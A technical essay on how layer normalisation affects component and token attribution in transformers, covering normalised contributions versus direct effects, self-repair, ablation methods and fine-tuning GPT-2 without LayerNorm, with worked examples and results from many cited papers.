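*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), a study of coordinates that reach extreme values, concludes that the next block's computation depends far more on the stream's direction than on its scale. It then infers that a single coordinate can grow very large without much altering that computation. This doesn't follow, because enlarging one coordinate, unlike scaling the whole stream, changes the stream's direction and makes all the other coordinates smaller after normalisation, as when N's larger write halved A's contribution to the logit.

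Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, rely on an exact version of the point about scale. They merge separately trained models by averaging their weights, and to line the models up they first need changes to the weights that leave a model's behaviour intact. One such change is to multiply everything that writes to the stream, including the embedding, by the same positive number g:

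1. The stream starts out g times longer.
2. The first sublayer's σ is also g times larger, so after the division it receives the same input as before.
3. The sublayer computes the same result, but its enlarged output weights make the vector it writes g times longer, in proportion to the stream.
4. The same happens at every later sublayer. The final normalisation removes g one last time, and the logits don't change.

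Setting g to 176 in Mistral 7B would reduce the average factor at layer 2 from 176 to 1, and the factor at layer 31 from 5.8 to 0.033. Writes that the post counts as amplified would count as compressed, yet the model would make the same predictions. With g at 0.01, the two factors would be 17,600 and 580. The 98.8% figure and the contrast between Mistral's early layers and Llama's therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of units, so the contrast doesn't show that Mistral gives early writes more weight.

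The constant ε breaks the symmetry slightly unless it is also multiplied by g². ε isn't always negligible, since at the common setting of 0.00001 it would be about twice the mean square of the start token's embedding in Mistral.

The landed value doesn't change with g, because the write and σ grow by the same factor. It is a meaningful measure of a write's size relative to the stream, but it depends on where the model stores its gains. Li and Shen fold γ into the weights that read the normalised stream. In Patrick0d's toy example, this would raise the scaling factor from 4 to 20 and Neuron A's landed write from 2.0 to 10. The reading weights for that coordinate would shrink to a fifth, so Neuron A's effect on the next sublayer would not change. An analyst can avoid this ambiguity by taking the dot product of the landed vector with the weights that read it, as direct logit attribution does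 with the unembedding vector.

Once the gains are folded in, Li and Shen can also rotate the whole stream into different coordinates and adjust the weights to compensate. A logit that relied on 11 coordinates might then rely on thousands. The sparsity that Patrick0d reports may reflect how training arranges information, but it isn't a property of the function the model computes.

Using one value of g for the entire network leaves the 30-to-1 ratio between layers 2 and 31 unchanged. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) shows that the ratio can change if the multiplier varies with depth. Mazaheri was studying when information inside a model becomes available for it to report, and wanted to exclude measurements that depend on arbitrary scale. One test doubled the stream in Qwen3.5-9B from layer 20 onwards by doubling everything that comes out of layer 20, including the part of the stream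 that passes through it, and enlarging later outputs to match. In 32-bit precision, no logit moved by more than 0.000014, although every later σ doubled. Mazaheri concludes that a quantity that shifts under such a change "supports no claim".

Mazaheri acknowledges that a standard pre-norm model has no multiplier on the path that carries the stream past a sublayer, so the rewritten network computes the same function with a slightly different architecture. Someone could therefore defend the 30-to-1 ratio as a true description of how γ/σ changes with depth in Mistral as built, but it still wouldn't describe a write's impact on the output.

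### Intent, impact and existing tools

Patrick0d compares raw attribution to measuring what someone intended to say instead of what was heard. "Intent" is a metaphor for an unscaled value, since a neuron doesn't represent any goal for its output. Normalisation doesn't disrupt an earlier plan either, because all the weights were trained with it in place. The usual size of a component's output therefore already reflects the σ that usually divides it.

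"Impact" is too strong a word for the rescaled value. The calculation holds σ fixed, although each component affects σ, and it leaves out how later components respond. Patrick0d raises the effect on σ as a question for future work and suggests setting raw outputs to zero to see whether other writes then land differently.

The post also says that most interpretability tools "completely miss" the rescaling, which was already untrue of standard direct logit attribution when Patrick0d wrote it. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* had included the shared final scaling two months earlier, and nostalgebraist's logit lens had normalised the stream since 2020. Later papers describe the practice as routine. For example, *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) defines "ordinary" direct logit attribution as applying the final normalisation with its denominator held fixed. In one example with Qwen3.5-2B, the contributions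 of the embedding and all the layers added up to within 0.04 logits of the true margin of 4.31. The paper then splits each layer's contribution into interpretable features. The final layer's net contribution was only 0.7 logits because other features mostly cancelled the 3.5 logits from features related to checking and verification.

Patrick0d's criticism is stronger against particular papers. Zeng and colleagues explicitly ignored layer normalisation a year after the post, and several well-known derivations before the post omitted it too. But correcting this for a logit means scaling every component with the final σ and γ, and using the values from each component's own layer would introduce a new error.

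### Tracing influence between layers

The intermediate normalisations do matter when explaining the input to another component. Suppose a neuron multiplies its normalised input by a weight vector v before applying its nonlinear function. An earlier component's contribution to this product has the same form as its contribution to a logit, but with v in place of the unembedding vector and with the σ and γ of the neuron's own normalisation. If N reads only the first coordinate, with a weight of 1, its input is 4 / 2.236 = 1.789, of which A supplies 1.342 and E 0.447. Using the final σ of 3 would understate both contributions.

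Using each reader's own scale also shows how a write weakens in later layers. The write stays in the stream at its original size, but as the stream grows, each later sublayer receives a smaller version of it. At GPT2-XL's growth rate of 4.5% per layer, and ignoring changes in the gains, a reader 29 layers after the first would receive the write at about 28% of the strength the first reader received.

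An attention head reads from many positions, each with its own σ. In the middle layers of Mistral, a vector written at the first position would reach a later head at about a fourteenth of the strength of a vector of the same length written at a typical position. Tracing information through that head therefore requires the σ of the position the information came from, not of the position where the head writes its output.

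Chen and colleagues trace contributions backwards in this way. Their algorithm scores every component against the target's direction and discards those below a threshold. It then works back from each remaining component, to source positions for attention and to individual neurons for MLPs, until it reaches the input embeddings. At each step, it treats a component's output as passing through one LayerNorm before it reaches the next set of weights. This matches GPT-2 and the Pythia models, which are pre-norm. The original BERT normalises after each addition, and Chen and colleagues say such models would need a different decomposition.

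## Models in which the raw output is never added to the stream

In a pre-norm model, each component's raw output goes into the residual stream unchanged, so an analyst who ignores normalisation at least adds up the same vectors as the model. In the other two architectures, the raw outputs don't add up to the stream, because a reordered-norm model rescales each sublayer's output before adding it and a post-norm model rescales the total after each addition.

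### Correcting a head's output in OLMo

OLMo 1 is a pre-norm model but OLMo 2 uses the reordered norm, so attribution code written for OLMo 1 could run on OLMo 2 without an error message and give wrong answers. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* says the reordered norm is meant to stabilise training and credits it to a 2021 paper by Liu and colleagues. *ArchSpace* (2026) lists the reordered norm for OLMo 3 as well. Gemma 2 normalises each component's input as well as its output, but it needs the same correction because only the output normalisation changes what a component adds to the stream.

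The correction follows from the formula. The raw output of an attention sublayer is the sum of its heads' outputs. The model divides this sum by its root mean square, σ′, and multiplies it by the gains γ′ of the output normalisation. Both operations distribute over the sum, so a head with raw output h adds

γ′ ⊙ h / σ′

to the stream. The final normalisation then rescales this again, with its own γ and σ. The head's normalised contribution to the logit of a token with unembedding vector w is

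(γ ⊙ γ′ ⊙ h / (σ × σ′)) · w.

The same formula applies to a neuron, with γ′ and σ′ from the MLP's output normalisation.

As with the final normalisation, the scale has to be computed from the whole sum. Suppose a sublayer has only two heads, A and B, which compute (3, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0, 0), and all gains are 1. Their sum is (3, 4, 0, 0). The mean of its squares is 6.25, so σ′ is √6.25 = 2.5.

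| | Raw output | Divided by the sublayer's σ′ | Divided by the head's own σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (3, 0, 0, 0) | (1.2, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0, 0) |
| Head B | (0, 4, 0, 0) | (0, 1.6, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 0, 0) |
| Sum | (3, 4, 0, 0) | (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0) | (2, 2, 0, 0) |

The model adds (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0), which only the middle column reproduces.

Raw measures rank the components correctly at a single position in a pre-norm model with equal gains, but not in these models, because σ′ differs between sublayers. A head with a raw measure of 3 in a sublayer where σ′ is 2.5 adds 1.2 in the token's direction, while a head with a raw measure of 1 in a sublayer where σ′ is 0.5 adds 2. The gains γ′ also differ between sublayers, so an analyst who folds gains into the unembedding vector needs a separate folded vector for each sublayer.

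This may be relevant to the weak results that Gema and colleagues got from ranking heads in Gemma-3-27B by raw dot products. If that model normalises sublayer outputs as Gemma 2 does, their scores left out a factor that varies from layer to layer, and including it would be a simpler first step than switching to a tuned lens.

Errors in the relative size of layers' contributions matter most when the contributions have opposite signs. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) finds that layers in OLMo 2, and more strongly in Gemma 2, tend to correct the previous layer's output. If one layer contributes 2.0 logits and the next contributes −1.8, together they raise the token's logit by 0.2. Overstating the second contribution by 20% would make them appear to lower it by 0.16.

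OLMo 2's sublayers read the stream without normalising it first, so, unlike in pre-norm models, a write reaches every later sublayer at the same strength. The model does normalise the queries and keys, the vectors that determine a head's attention weights, and Kim and colleagues regard this as serving the same role as normalising the input. This normalisation requires no correction to a head's output, because the decomposition uses the attention weights from the actual run.

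An appendix to *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* shows how large the error can be in a real model. In OLMo-3, a head-by-head reconstruction from raw outputs came to 3.05 where it should have been 1. Multiplying each output by its layer's γ/σ brought it to 0.9999. In Llama-3.1, which is pre-norm, the same procedure gave 1.0008 without the correction, which suggests that the error in OLMo-3 came from the architecture and not from a fault elsewhere in the code.

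The correct factor depends on the coordinate, the layer and the position, so dividing every raw output by 3.05 would not have repaired the attribution. The revised paper replaces all the head-by-head results with corrected ones. One of the main experiments copied activations from one prompt's run into another's and then ran the rest of the network. It didn't depend on the decomposition, so its results were identical before and after the correction.

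### Following a write through a post-norm model

BERT normalises the stream after each addition (post-norm), so it rescales an early component's output again after every later addition.

Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, worked out what remains of each output at the end. If a component in sublayer k writes c, and the last sublayer is K, its part of the final vector is

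(γₖ ⊙ γₖ₊₁ ⊙ … ⊙ γ_K) ⊙ c / (σₖ × σₖ₊₁ × … × σ_K).

BERT-base has 24 sublayers, two in each of its 12 layers, so it rescales the first attention sublayer's output 24 times and the last MLP's output once. BERT uses LayerNorm, so the full formula also has to account for the means that LayerNorm subtracts and the offsets it adds. Mickus and colleagues collect these in a separate term, along with the sublayers' own constant offsets. With that term included, the parts summed to BERT's output vectors to within 0.0000001.

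The four-coordinate example changes considerably if the model is post-norm. The stream starts as E's (1, 2, 0, 0), with RMSNorm and gains of 1 as before:

1. Head A adds (3, 0, 0, 0), for a total of (4, 2, 0, 0). σ is 2.236, so the stream becomes (1.789, 0.894, 0, 0).
2. Neuron N adds (0, 0, 0, 4), for a total of (1.789, 0.894, 0, 4). σ happens to be 2.236 again, and the final vector is (0.8, 0.4, 0, 1.789).

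The two divisions together divide A's write by 5, so A contributes 0.6 to the target's logit and E contributes 0.2. In the pre-norm version, they contributed 1.0 and 0.333. N's later write goes through only one division, which reduces it from 4 to 1.789. This is nearly three times A's 0.6, although A's raw output was 3. Dividing the raw outputs by the final σ alone would give 1.789 for the target's logit instead of 0.8.

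The effect compounds over many layers. If the gains were 1 and σ were 1.1 at each of the 24 normalisations, a vector from the first sublayer would end up about a ninth as large as an equal vector from the last. The gains in trained models can counteract or strengthen this shrinkage.

Mickus and colleagues measured each term's importance in BERT-base by taking its dot product with the whole vector and dividing by the vector's squared length, which makes the shares sum to 1. The input embedding dominated at first, but its share fell to 0.045 by the last layer. The MLPs' combined share was 0.4 or more in most layers, while attention's never averaged above 0.3. The offsets and means accounted for up to 23% of the output.

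They also warn that the terms are not independent, because each σ depends on what earlier components wrote.

### Attributing the output to input words

Much of the research on post-norm attribution concerns input tokens instead of components. The arithmetic is similar, because an attention sublayer's output is a sum of vectors from different positions. An analyst can split this sum by source token and carry each part through the normalisation.

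Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, did this for one attention sublayer at a time, including the addition and normalisation that follow. They split LayerNorm exactly by dividing every part by the σ of the whole sum. They compared the length of the vector that other tokens contributed to a position with the length of the vector from the position's own token. Attention weights alone attributed 97.1% of the total to other tokens in BERT-base. This share fell to 22.3% when they measured vector lengths and included the original stream, and to 18.8% when they also included the normalisation.

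Most of the fall therefore comes from including the stream, which attention weights ignore. The last step, a drop from 22.3% to 18.8%, is more informative about normalisation. Both lengths in the ratio are divided by the same σ, which cancels, so the drop must come from the gains and the subtraction of the mean. In BERT, normalisation shrinks what attention brings in from other tokens more than it shrinks the token's own information.

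Researchers often use a method called rollout to extend attribution from single layers to the whole model. For each layer, they build a matrix of how much each token contributed to each position's output, then multiply the matrices together. *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) extends the decomposition by Kobayashi and colleagues to the second normalisation in each layer, which follows the MLP, and combines it with rollout.

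The results were checked against gradient saliency, which scores a token by multiplying its embedding by the output's sensitivity to that embedding. The models were versions of BERT fine-tuned to classify movie reviews, the logical relation between two sentences, and hate speech. The table gives the average rank correlation between the two sets of scores.

| Included in the attribution | Movie reviews | Sentence pairs | Hate speech |
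|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and the original stream | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same, with the first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same, with both normalisations | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Adding the first normalisation made the description of the model more complete, but the attributions no longer agreed with saliency. Modarressi and colleagues trace this to a few coordinates with extreme gains. The gains of the two normalisations tended to be opposite in these coordinates, with large negative correlations across layers, and they speculate that the extremes partly cancel.

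Suppose the first normalisation has gains of 5 and 1 and the second has gains of 0.2 and 1. One token contributes (1, 0) and another contributes (0, 2). After the first set of gains, their lengths are 5 and 2, so the first token looks more important. After both sets, the lengths are 1 and 2 again, so ranking the tokens after only the first set gives the wrong order, even though every step up to that point was correct.

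A rival method suggests that this explanation, though plausible, is incomplete. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) introduced ALTI, which includes only the first normalisation. ALTI measures a contribution by its closeness to the sublayer's whole output rather than by its length, and calculates closeness from the sum of the absolute differences across coordinates. It gives a score of zero to any contribution that is further from the output than the zero vector is, and rescales the remaining scores to sum to 1.

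ALTI and GlobEnc were tested by deleting the words each ranked highest and measuring how far the probability of the predicted class fell, averaged over several deletion rates. For BERT on movie reviews, the average fall was 0.317 with ALTI's ranking and 0.174 with GlobEnc's. ALTI also did better in the other five combinations of model and dataset.

One possible reason is that ordinary length squares every coordinate, so a few extreme gains can dominate it. ALTI instead uses a sum of absolute differences, partly because it is less sensitive to such extremes. If this is right, the first normalisation was harmful in GlobEnc's test mainly because of how the method turned vectors into scores. The two papers also evaluated attributions differently. In the deletion test on movie reviews, a version of the saliency method that GlobEnc used as its reference scored only 0.199, so agreement with saliency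 is weak evidence that an attribution is right.

GlobEnc also leaves out what the MLP adds. The MLP's output affects σ in the second normalisation, but no token receives credit for the output itself, so the parts don't sum to the layer's output. The omission is large if the MLPs supply 40% or more of the vector, as Mickus and colleagues found. The MLP's output is hard to divide among tokens because its nonlinear function doesn't distribute over a sum. In *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) got around this with integrated gradients, a technique that raises a function's inputs from zero to their actual values and adds up each input's effect along the way. The resulting parts sum to the function's output.

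When they included the MLP, they found that its raw output has very large values in a few coordinates, and that the normalisation after it tends to have small gains in those same coordinates. In BERT layers where the MLP changed the attributions substantially, the correlation between the gains and the size of the MLP's output ranged from −0.45 to −0.78. When they ignored the 1% of coordinates with the smallest gains, the MLP's average effect on the attributions fell from 0.21 to 0.09, on a scale where 0 means no change in the ranking of token pairs. Using the raw output would therefore exaggerate the coordinates that the normalisation scales down. In GPT-2, which is pre-norm, the same pattern was weaker and appeared at the next layer's input.

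Rollout also loses the directions of the vectors, because it multiplies tables of scores. Two contributions that point in opposite directions cancel in the model, but both count as positive in the tables. DecompX, a 2023 successor to GlobEnc, avoids this by carrying the vectors through all the layers. *NormXLogit* (Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar, 2024) compared DecompX with gradient methods on BERT. Hiding the words that DecompX ranked highest in movie reviews reduced the probability of the predicted class by 0.574 on average, compared with 0.367 for the best gradient method. The paper reports no DecompX results for Llama 2, because the method was built for models like BERT and might require too much computation at that size.

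### A logit lens for a post-norm chess network

The logit lens also needs adapting for post-norm models. In a pre-norm model, applying the final readout to the stream after layer k is equivalent to setting every later sublayer's output to zero. In a post-norm model, the later normalisations still apply even when the sublayer outputs are zero. Applying the readout directly after layer k skips those normalisations, so the vector lacks the gains present in the readout's usual input.

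*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reads out layer k of the 15-layer chess network Leela by setting all later attention and MLP outputs to zero while still applying each later normalisation and its gains. It recomputes the mean and σ each time because the shortened stream has different statistics. It drops the later normalisations' offsets on the grounds that, like the sublayers' outputs, they are additions from later layers. Keeping the offsets changed the share of chess puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

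Without the later outputs, most of the repeated division is redundant, since dividing a vector by its σ twice gives the same result as doing it once. The extra normalisations are still necessary because of their gains, which multiply together across layers and can change the vector's direction considerably.

To test whether the readouts were meaningful, the authors had them play chess against one another, always choosing the top-rated move. The readout of the input alone had an Elo rating (a standard measure of chess strength) of 351. The rating rose to 1,117 after layer 11, counting from 0, and 1,670 after layer 13, while the full network reached 2,268. Using the lens, the authors also found puzzles that an intermediate layer solved but the full network got wrong. In 63.4% of those, the solution was still the top move after the last attention sublayer, so the final MLP caused the change.

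As with the pre-norm logit lens, the changes between these readings are not contributions. Leela multiplies the stream by about 2.34 before each addition to stabilise training, so computing its contributions requires this extra factor. The recorded values of σ reflect the multiplication, and using them without the multiplier would understate a write by a factor of nearly 5,000 after ten further sublayers.

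### Checking that the parts add up

As in pre-norm models, the best test of an attribution is whether the parts add up to the value the model used. The table gives the scaling that should make them match.

| Architecture | What a component's raw output becomes in the final vector |
|---|---|
| Pre-norm | Scaled once, by the final γ/σ |
| Reordered norm | Scaled by γ/σ of its sublayer's whole output, then by the final γ/σ |
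| Post-norm | Scaled by γ/σ of its own sublayer's normalisation and of every later one |

It is best to check a single sublayer first, because an error there is much easier to locate than one in the final logit, which combines contributions from dozens of layers. In a reordered-norm model, the analyst compares the vector that the attention sublayer adds to the stream with the sum of the heads' corrected outputs. In a post-norm model, the comparison is with the stream just after the normalisation.

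The comparison should cover every coordinate, because a single summary number can miss a mistake. In the two-head example, parts that summed to (1.6, 1.2, 0, 0) would have the right length but the wrong direction. A loose threshold can also miss errors. The OLMo-3 check accepted anything from 0.90 to 1.10, which would allow an 8% error in every head, although the actual error was much smaller. In 32-bit precision, agreement to several decimal places is a reasonable standard.

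The analyst also has to run the test on the vectors before converting them to scores. Lengths don't add the way vectors do, since (3, 0) and (−3, 0) each have length 3 but sum to zero. ALTI's scores always sum to 1, so their total can't reveal a missing normalisation.

The way the test fails often indicates the cause. If the sum is too large or too small by a factor that varies between layers, an output normalisation is probably missing. If the discrepancy is the same across different texts, offsets are probably missing.

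A model can pass the test at the final vector even if its score can't be split exactly. Leela's move scores come from a further network with a nonlinear function, so the parts of the final vector don't translate directly into parts of a move's score. In OLMo, only the final normalisation and a dot product follow the final vector, so the logit can also be split exactly.

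## The direct effect of removing a component

Unlike the normalised contribution, a component's direct effect includes the change in σ that comes from removing its output from the final stream. To compute it, the analyst subtracts the component's vector c from the final stream x, normalises the remainder with its own σ, and compares the two logits:

direct effect of c = logit from x − logit from (x − c).

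All the other components keep their outputs from the actual run, so the calculation repeats only the final readout.

In the four-coordinate example, removing head A has these results:

| | With A | Without A | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final stream | (4, 2, 0, 4) | (1, 2, 0, 4) | |
| σ | 3 | 2.291 | 0.709 |
| Target's logit | 1.333 | 0.436 | 0.897 |
| Rival's logit | 0.667 | 0.873 | −0.206 |
| Target's lead over the rival | 0.667 | −0.436 | 1.103 |

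A's normalised contribution was 1.0 to both the target's logit and its lead. It overstates the direct effect on the logit by 0.103 and understates the direct effect on the lead by the same amount. The reason is that a smaller σ enlarges whatever the other components contribute. With S for σ in the actual run and S′ for σ after the removal,

direct effect = normalised contribution − (S/S′ − 1) × contribution of everything else.

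Here S/S′ is 1.309. The other components contributed 0.333 to the target's logit, so enlarging their contribution makes the logit fall less. They contributed −0.333 to the target's lead over the rival, because E contributes more to the rival's logit than to the target's, so enlarging their contribution makes the lead fall further. The sign of the error therefore depends on whether the analyst is explaining the logit or the lead.

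Direct effects don't generally add up to the logit. E's direct effect on the target's logit is 0.133 and N's is −0.456, so the three direct effects sum to 0.575, while the logit is 1.333.

### Two quantities with one name

Researchers use "direct effect" both for this quantity and for the normalised contribution. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) define it causally, as the change in the model's output when one component's output is changed and the others keep their original values. But when they derive a formula, they also hold σ at its original value, which gives the normalised contribution. They write in the heading that this result "approximates" the direct effect, but treat the two as equal in the equations below it. The equality is exact if σ counts as another internal variable to hold fixed, but only approximate if σ is part of the step that computes the output.

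*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) also computes "direct effects" with a fixed scaling factor, which gives the values for all components at once. Rushing and Nanda (2024) use the term the same way in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, and note in a footnote that their direct effects use the original scaling factors. "Direct effect" in both papers therefore means "normalised contribution", which matters when comparing their numbers with those in other papers.

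*Successor Heads* (2023) measures a head's direct effect by subtracting its output at the end of the model, adding a replacement, and recomputing LayerNorm before the readout. Baroni and colleagues also recompute LayerNorm for the direct effect, and they call the version with fixed σ direct logit attribution. Their usage is clearer because it gives each quantity its own name.

### How the change of scale enters the logit

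Rushing and Nanda derive an identity that separates the two parts of the change. It also applies when the analyst replaces a component's output with another vector instead of deleting it. Let w be the token's unembedding vector with the gains folded in, and Δh the change in the component's output.

1. The original logit is x · w / S.
2. After the change, the stream is x + Δh and the logit is (x + Δh) · w / S′.
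3. Putting both parts on the old scale turns this into (S/S′) × (logit + Δcontribution), where Δcontribution is Δh · w / S.
4. Subtracting the original logit gives

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × Δcontribution.

For A, the first term is 0.309 × 1.333 = 0.412 and the second is 1.309 × −1.0 = −1.309. They add up to −0.897, as in the table. In a LayerNorm model, "logit" in the first term has to exclude the fixed offset β · w, because a change in σ doesn't rescale it.

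Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the component's contribution. If a head contributed 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Later heads and MLPs can produce self-repair by changing their outputs, but the identity shows that it can also occur when their outputs stay the same. Removing A lowers the target's logit by 0.897 instead of 1.0, so the final normalisation produces a self-repair of 0.103.

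A smaller σ spreads all the logits further apart, which helps whichever token gets the highest logit from the remaining components. The effect is therefore a repair only if that token is the target. Measured on the target's lead, the same change in σ produces a self-repair of −0.103, so it adds to the damage.

Small changes in σ can matter. Rushing and Nanda point out that if S/S′ is 1.02, a gap of 10 logits between two tokens grows by 0.2. For comparison, they regard a head's contribution as significant when it exceeds about 1 logit.

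### Why removal usually shrinks the stream

Under RMSNorm, σ is proportional to the length of the stream. If r is the sum of all the other components' outputs, removing c reduces the squared length by

|c|² + 2(c · r).

The first term is always positive, so the stream shrinks unless c points against the other components strongly enough for the second term to outweigh the first. For A, the two terms are 9 and 6, so the sum of squares falls by 15, from 36 to 21.

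Rushing and Nanda add that components' outputs are often correlated, which makes the second term positive. They expect this especially where a head strongly favours the correct token, since other components probably favour it too.

The kind of ablation matters because the replacement vector has its own length. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros, mean ablation with its average output, and resample ablation with its output on another text. Suppose A writes (0, 0, 3, 0) on a second prompt, so its average over the two prompts is (1.5, 0, 1.5, 0).

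| Replacement for A's output | σ | Fall in target's logit if σ stayed at 3 | Fall with σ recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2.291 | 1.000 | 0.897 |
| Average | 2.669 | 0.500 | 0.397 |
| Output on the second prompt | 2.739 | 1.000 | 0.968 |

Resampling replaces the original vector with one of the same length, but the replacement here doesn't overlap with E, so σ still falls a little. An average is usually shorter than the outputs it is taken over, because the parts that differ between texts partly cancel.

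Rushing and Nanda observed the same order in Pythia-160M, a small open model. They ablated one head in its last layer on a million tokens of The Pile, a large text collection, and kept the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most to the correct answer. σ fell on 90.66% of these tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. The selection favours tokens where the head's output aligns with the rest of the model's, so the percentages may be lower on other tokens.

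Pythia's last layer is convenient for testing the effect of normalisation. Attention and the MLP in each Pythia layer read the same input, so no later component reads a last-layer head's output, and any self-repair must come from the final normalisation. When Rushing and Nanda zero-ablated another head in that layer, the correct token's logit sometimes rose, even though the head had contributed positively. Under the formula for the direct effect, the logit rises when the other components' contribution grows by more than the removed head had contributed.

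Whether zero ablation changes σ more than the other two methods depends on the head. For one last-layer head in GPT-2 Small, it changed σ much more, but for another head all three methods had similar effects.

### How much self-repair comes from normalisation?

Rushing and Nanda estimated the size of this effect across models by resample-ablating individual heads, again on the top 2% of tokens for each head. They subtracted the changes in later heads' and MLPs' contributions from the total self-repair and attributed the remainder to the final LayerNorm. The remainder averaged around 30% of the ablated head's contribution in many layers.

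They describe this figure as an indication of direction, not a precise measurement. Some tokens gave extreme percentages, so they capped each token's value between 0 and 100% before averaging. Capping can make the average positive when the true average is zero. For example, token values of −50% and 50% average to zero, but to 25% after capping. They also warn in an appendix that the result may partly reflect how often LayerNorm's effect was larger than the head's entire contribution.

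The paper is also inconsistent about what the 30% is a share of. In some places it is the share of a head's contribution that LayerNorm makes up for, and in others it is LayerNorm's share of all self-repair. The calculation supports only the first reading. The two shares can be very different. If self-repair made up for 60% of a head's contribution and LayerNorm accounted for 30 of those 60 percentage points, LayerNorm's share of self-repair would be 50%.

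Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found a much smaller role for normalisation. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and identified one or two neurons in each that accounted for more than half of the model's preference for the correct answer. When they altered these neurons, later components partly compensated, but rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked.

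The two estimates don't contradict each other. Ahmad and colleagues moved each neuron's activation towards its value on a matching statement with the opposite truth value, which doesn't necessarily reduce the residual stream's norm. They also measured changes in the effects of particular later components, whereas Rushing and Nanda's remainder includes the rescaling of the entire logit. The amount of self-repair through normalisation therefore depends partly on the experiment.

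### A 49% average error in GPT-2 Small

Baroni and colleagues measured how far normalised contributions differ from direct effects. They ran GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens from a filtered version of The Pile, and computed both quantities for every attention head and the correct next token. The average absolute difference between the two was 49.07% of the average absolute direct effect, with a 95% confidence interval of 29.92% to 66.10%.

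An error of this size is possible even if removing one of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads barely changes σ. Suppose a head contributes 0.3 logits and everything else contributes 10. If removing the head makes S/S′ equal to 1.01, its direct effect is 0.3 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.2. The error is 0.1, half the direct effect. For a given change in σ, the error depends on what the other components contribute, so it can be large compared with the contribution of the removed head.

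This fits Baroni and colleagues' observation that the errors were not consistently proportional to the direct effects, so they divided the average error by the average direct effect instead of averaging each head's percentage error. The 49% figure is not the error to expect for a typical head, and the heads that matter most for a prediction may have much smaller relative errors.

The figure also depends on two choices in the measurement. Baroni and colleagues subtract the head's output completely, which tends to change σ more than other kinds of removal. They also use a single token's logit. If every logit were around −50 before any fixed offset, a 1% enlargement would lower them all by about 0.5. This would count as an error, even though a shift shared by all the logits doesn't affect the probabilities. Rushing and Nanda avoid this by subtracting the average logit first. Baroni and colleagues'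 formula has no such step, so the error in a logit difference could be quite different.

A measure can get the size of components' effects badly wrong and still rank the components correctly. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) studied how GPT-2 completes a date range with a later year. Its main analysis multiplied components' outputs by the unembedding matrix. As a check, it also replaced each component's output with its output on another prompt, only on the direct path to the logits. For three important neurons, the two methods gave essentially identical patterns that differed only in magnitude. Some of that difference may come from the replacement outputs and not from σ. The result supports using the unembedding method to find important neurons, but not to predict how much removing them would change a logit.

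### Removing LayerNorm by fine-tuning

If σ were constant, a component's normalised contribution would equal its direct effect. Baroni and colleagues made σ constant in versions of GPT-2 by replacing the σ in each LayerNorm with a fixed number, the average σ over the tokens in a training batch, and training the model further so that its weights could adapt.

Replacing every LayerNorm at once ruined the model, so they did it in stages. In GPT-2 Small, they trained normally for 20 steps and then fixed σ at the MLP inputs, one layer every two steps. Next they fixed it at the attention query and key inputs, then at the value inputs, and finally at the last normalisation at step 104. Training continued to step 300, using about 157 million tokens and taking 1.5 hours on one GPU. The training loss also penalised differences in σ between positions.

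The resulting model had an average error of 0.00%, as the algebra requires. A control model that kept LayerNorm but received the same amount of fine-tuning had an error of 57.85%, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the improvement.

The resulting language model was slightly worse. Cross-entropy loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct token, so lower is better.

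| Loss on filtered Pile | Original | Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

For GPT-2 Small, the increase of 0.086 over the original means the typical probability of the correct token is about 8% lower. Fine-tuning for longer didn't close the gap to the control model.

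Averages on clean text also hide rare failures. On the unfiltered Pile, the XL model without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.44 for the original, although the medians were close. Three text samples caused the high average, with losses of up to 5 million on single tokens. The samples contained tokens or token combinations missing from the fine-tuning data.

Two later projects used related methods. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) removed all 25 normalisations from a GPT-2-sized model with a different attention function. The resulting model's loss was only 0.0087 higher than the original's, though about 1.3 billion tokens of extra training may have offset some of the increase caused by the removal. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) removes the normalisations gradually. One version keeps the final LayerNorm and has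 losses in the same range as Baroni and colleagues' models, but it wouldn't make direct logit attribution exact because σ still varies at the final readout.

Direct effects measured in a model without LayerNorm are exact for that model, but not for the model it came from. In GPT-2 Medium, attention in an early layer raises the length of the stream at the first position from about 500 to 3,600. Without LayerNorm, the length at that position stays between about 300 and 500. The modified models are also more confident in their predictions, and the neurons that normally regulate confidence no longer work. Baroni and colleagues advise caution in using these models as stand-ins for the originals.

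The conference version of the paper, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, says only that these models can perform comparably without LayerNorm. The first version had made the stronger claim that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". Neither version reports tests on a recent large model.

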